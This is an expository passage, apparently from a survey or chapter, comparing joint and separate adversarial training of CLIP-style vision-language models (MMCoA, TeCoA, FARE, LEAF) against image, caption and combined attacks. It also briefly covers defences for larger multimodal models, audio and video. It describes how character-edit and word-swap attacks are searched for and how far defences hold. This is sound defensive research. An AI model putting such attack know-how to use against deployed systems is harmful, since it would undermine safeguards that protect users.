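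The runs with one loss may also have had poorer training settings. TeCoA uses the same kind of image loss as the image-loss-only run but scored 41.47% under the image attack, nearly nine points higher. MMCoA scores five points higher than TeCoA against image attacks on ImageNet and half a point lower on CIFAR-10.

### Who could change the class names

The text attack mostly changes the category name in captions such as "This is a photo of a dog", because that word has the most effect on the prediction. In zero-shot classification, the person who uploads a picture doesn't write these captions, and the operator can compute their embeddings once and store them. An attacker who could edit the captions could do far more than replace one word, for example by swapping the labels of two categories.

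Text attacks are more realistic in retrieval, where someone could actually carry them out. Zhou and colleagues tested their ImageNet-trained encoders on MSCOCO retrieval, using Co-Attack with an image budget of 2/255. In caption retrieval, the correct caption ranked first 13.22% of the time with MMCoA, 10.94% with TeCoA and 3.94% with the original CLIP. In image retrieval, MMCoA and TeCoA both scored 7.4%. MMCoA's 18-point lead over TeCoA on ImageNet therefore shrinks to about two points in caption retrieval and disappears in image retrieval. Training on real captions instead of category names might help more.

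An attack can change the meaning of a category name, as it can with a film review, and a category name provides almost no context for choosing a replacement with the same meaning. If BERT-Attack replaces "dog" with "cat", the text loss trains the model to match pictures of dogs with a caption about cats.

Robustness to changed names also transferred poorly. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained on ImageNet and tested on 14 other datasets. MMCoA averaged 21.9% under the combined attack and TeCoA 20.5%, but TeCoA did slightly better under the image attack alone. Under the text attack alone, none of the methods improved much on the original CLIP, and TeCoA's average was lower than CLIP's in every setting. With only a few training pictures per category, ordinary fine-tuning on clean pairs gave the best protection against text attacks. These results suggest that MMCoA's text encoder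 learned substitutes for the names it trained on more than it learned to handle altered words in general.

MMCoA scored 22.89% on ImageNet in this experiment, compared with 30.02% in the earlier one, although it trained on all of ImageNet both times. TeCoA's score was the same in both experiments, and Zhou and colleagues do not explain why MMCoA's changed. With the lower score, MMCoA's lead on ImageNet is 11 points.

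### Training the text encoder separately

Abad Rocamora and colleagues made CLIP's text encoder robust without training the image encoder at the same time. Their method, LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning), applies FARE's idea to text. It trains the encoder to give an altered sentence the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean one:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{d_{\text{Lev}}(t,t')\le k,\;t'\in\mathcal{C}(t)}\big\|E_T(t')-E_T^{\text{orig}}(t)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

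Here d_Lev is the Levenshtein distance, k is the number of character edits allowed, and 𝒞(t) can exclude edits that create a new English word. The training needs no pictures or labels.

The inner search has two stages. For a caption such as "a photo of a dog", it works as follows:

1. Pick ρ positions at random, put a space in each of them in turn, and keep the position where this moves the embedding furthest.
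2. Try ρ random characters in that position, and keep the one that moves the embedding furthest.

If the first stage picks the "o" in "dog", the second might change the word to "dxg". It could not change it to "dig" when the training excludes changes that produce another real word.

With ρ = 50, the search tests 100 versions of every caption, whatever its length. Charmer, an earlier attack, tests every position in a caption and then every character in the most promising positions. For a 60-character caption and a 70-character alphabet, Charmer tests roughly 121 + 70 = 191 versions if it keeps one position and 121 + 20 × 70 = 1,521 if it keeps 20. Testing a fixed number of versions also lets the developer process a whole batch of captions together.

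Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared the attacks by training a small CLIP model with each attack for one pass through the data. They tested each model on AG-News, a set of news stories in four categories, using the 20-position version of Charmer (Charmer-20) with one character edit. Accuracies are in percent, and times are for attacking 128 captions.

| Attack used in training | Clean | Attacked | Seconds per batch |
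|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer, 20 positions | 76.7 | 60.2 | 118.19 |
| Charmer, 1 position | 76.4 | 60.2 | 15.17 |
| LEAF, ρ = 50 | 76.6 | 59.8 | 3.23 |
| LEAF, ρ = 20 | 76.9 | 58.3 | 1.83 |

LEAF with ρ = 50 is about 37 times as fast as Charmer-20, the slower version of Charmer, and nearly five times as fast as the one-position version. The second comparison is more useful because the one-position version produced an equally robust model. The full training made 30 passes over 80,000 captions, or 18,750 batches. At the measured speeds, the attacks alone would take about 17 hours with LEAF and almost 26 days with Charmer-20, and longer on larger models.

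On a larger CLIP model, LEAF raised accuracy on AG-News after one character edit from 44.5% to 63.3%. Much of this gain did not require a search. Training with a single random edit (ρ = 1) raised accuracy by 9.9 points, compared with 18.7 points for ρ = 50. Random noise had done little to make image classifiers robust in 2014, but an attacker has far fewer options when editing a character than when changing thousands of pixels, so random edits may come closer to the worst case.

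The rule against creating new words mattered more for image classification than for text. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed any one-character edit, clean ImageNet accuracy fell to 65.5%, from 74.7% for CLIP with a FARE image encoder and the original text encoder. An unrestricted edit can turn "a photo of a cat" into "a photo of a car", and training then moves the embedding of the second caption towards the first, so the text encoder loses distinctions needed to classify images. With the rule, robustness to text edits improved about as much as without it, and ImageNet accuracy changed little.

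### Why separate training can cover both inputs

FARE and LEAF each keep one encoder's embeddings close to those of the original CLIP, so the two encoders remain compatible after separate training. In tests on ImageNet and AG-News, only models with both robust encoders resisted both image and text attacks. Those tests altered either the image or the text, but not both at once, so they don't measure resistance to a combined attack.

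The bound that Schlarmann and colleagues proved for the image encoder does extend to a combined attack on a matching model. Suppose an attack moves the picture's embedding, of length ‖v_I‖, by at most d_I, and the caption's embedding, of length ‖v_T‖, by at most d_T. The change in their cosine similarity is then at most

$$\frac{2d_I}{\|v_I\|}+\frac{2d_T}{\|v_T\|}$$

The two effects can at most add up, because a matching model compares the embeddings only at the end. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.27 to the dog caption and 0.24 to the cat caption, and either attack can change a similarity by at most 0.01. Neither attack alone can change the answer, but together they could lower the dog score to 0.25 and raise the cat score to 0.26. A developer who trains the encoders separately therefore has to leave a larger margin, but doesn't need to search over pairs.

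That assurance does not extend to a fusion model, which processes pictures and words together, so an altered word can change how the model responds to an altered region of the picture. The case for joint training is therefore stronger for fusion models. VILLA was built for them, but it alters embeddings, which is not a realistic attack. MMCoA does use real word swaps, but on a matching model.

### Several captions for one picture

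Category names give each picture one correct caption, but people describe the same photograph in many ways. Futa Waseda and colleagues studied this problem in work first posted in 2024. They found that training vision-language models on both altered pictures and altered captions protected them much better against attacks on both inputs than training with only one input altered.

They also found that training with only one caption for each picture limited the gain. If the only caption for a photograph is "a man rides a horse", training treats "a rider on a beach" as wrong for it, even when both are true. Adding captions and varied versions of the pictures helped only when the new pairs matched, differed enough from the existing ones, and were not too unlike the data on which the model would be used. A random rewording may not match the picture, and a very unusual one may be too unlike that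 data. Set-level attacks such as SGA use all of a picture's captions, so training on one caption leaves out part of what the attacker can use.

### Larger multi-modal models

The developer of a larger system that answers in words must also choose whether to update the image encoder, the language model or both during training. In *AI Safety in Practice*, Rashid and Rivas (2024) compared these options on a captioning model with an image transformer and GPT-2, an early language model. They used FGSM with a step size of 0.1 to alter only the images, so this was not multi-modal adversarial training even when they updated the whole model.

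BLEU scores captions from 0 to 1 by their overlap with captions written by people. On COCO, the model scored 0.281 with ordinary training and 0.143 with adversarial examples. Training the whole model on clean and attacked pictures gave 0.289, training only GPT-2 gave 0.250, and training only the image encoder gave 0.092.

Rashid and Rivas conclude that the language model contributes most to robustness. But a score of 0.092 is worse than the 0.143 with adversarial examples, which suggests that training the encoder alone broke its connection to GPT-2. Malik and colleagues got the opposite result when they trained LLaVA's language model behind a fragile encoder. Rashid and Rivas also used only a one-step attack, so their scores are weak evidence of robustness.

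Some developers have trained large models against attacks on both image and text inputs so that the models don't answer harmful requests. Ziyi Yin and colleagues did this in 2025 with SafeMLLM, which alters embeddings that represent an image and added text.

### Audio and video

There is less research on attacks through sound than through pictures and text. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes extra searches made to cover audio attacks adequately. Attacks on several inputs also work outside images and captions. Jiang and colleagues describe one on models that answer questions about videos. It alters a few frames, guided by the motion between frames. Changing the video and the text together did more damage than changing either alone.

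The audio and video defences in their survey use other methods. SpeechGuard adds light noise to a recording to disrupt an attack. It greatly reduced the success of PGD attacks on speech, but like any noise-based defence, it needs testing with an adaptive attack. Other researchers have fine-tuned video models on edited clips, such as memes with added effects. These edits resemble what people post online, but nobody chooses them to exploit a weakness in the model, so the method is closer to ordinary data augmentation than to adversarial training.

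In 2021, Yapeng Tian and Chenliang Xu tested networks that recognise events in videos from sound and images. They attacked the sound, the frames, and both together. Under the combined attack, a network that used both inputs could be less robust than one that used a single input, so a second input does not necessarily protect a network when the attacker can alter it too.

An attacker can also make a multi-modal system fail by altering only one input. *MMCert* (2024) cites an attack on a driving system with several sensors that altered only the camera images, because the camera was considered the cheapest sensor to compromise. The paper offers a provable defence instead of adversarial training. It assumes an attacker who can add, delete or modify a limited number of elements in each input, such as pixels or pieces of audio. The guarantee holds for any attack within those limits, including new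 ones. But PGD usually changes every pixel slightly, which exceeds the limit on the number of changed pixels, so the guarantee does not apply.

### Joint or separate training

The published scores for MMCoA and LEAF cannot be used to determine which approach is more robust, because the tests used different attacks. MMCoA was tested against word swaps and an image budget of 1/255. The LEAF tests used character edits, with FARE image encoders tested at 2/255. Zhou and colleagues compared MMCoA only with methods that had not trained on altered text, so its lead under combined attacks shows that defending the text encoder helps, but not that the two encoders have to train together.

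Separate training is more convenient for developers. FARE needs only pictures and LEAF needs only text, so each can use whatever data is available, and a developer can defend against a new text attack without changing the image encoder. The new encoders also fit into systems built for the original CLIP. Abad Rocamora and colleagues put theirs into the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion and got better pictures from prompts with altered characters. MMCoA's losses do not keep its embeddings close to CLIP's, so a system built on the original encoders would probably need retraining to use MMCoA's.

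MMCoA also took longer to train. With 50 pictures per category, Zhou and colleagues trained it for 28 passes through the data and TeCoA for ten, because MMCoA was harder to fit. Each pass took a little over an hour on their hardware. In that experiment, MMCoA led by 19.0% to 15.6% on the 14 other datasets. The extra training makes the comparison less equal, but it probably doesn't explain the lead, because they judged that both methods' accuracy under image and combined attacks had levelled off by the end.

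There is little evidence on how either method handles threats left out of training. Co-Attack was not part of MMCoA's training, but it uses the same word-replacement method and kind of pixel noise as the training attacks, and the researchers kept the budget at 1/255 in the classification tests. LEAF was trained on single-character edits and was still the most robust of the models compared when attackers could change up to five characters, but this is a larger version of the same threat. Neither result is much evidence of robustness to rotated pictures, fog, paraphrases or inserted sentences.

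A more informative test would compare joint and separate training with the same model, data and amount of computation, using real captions instead of category names. It would then attack the trained models with changes to both the image and the text that were not used in either kind of training. For a fusion model, joint training would also need to include pairs in which both the image and the text have been changed, which MMCoA does not do.
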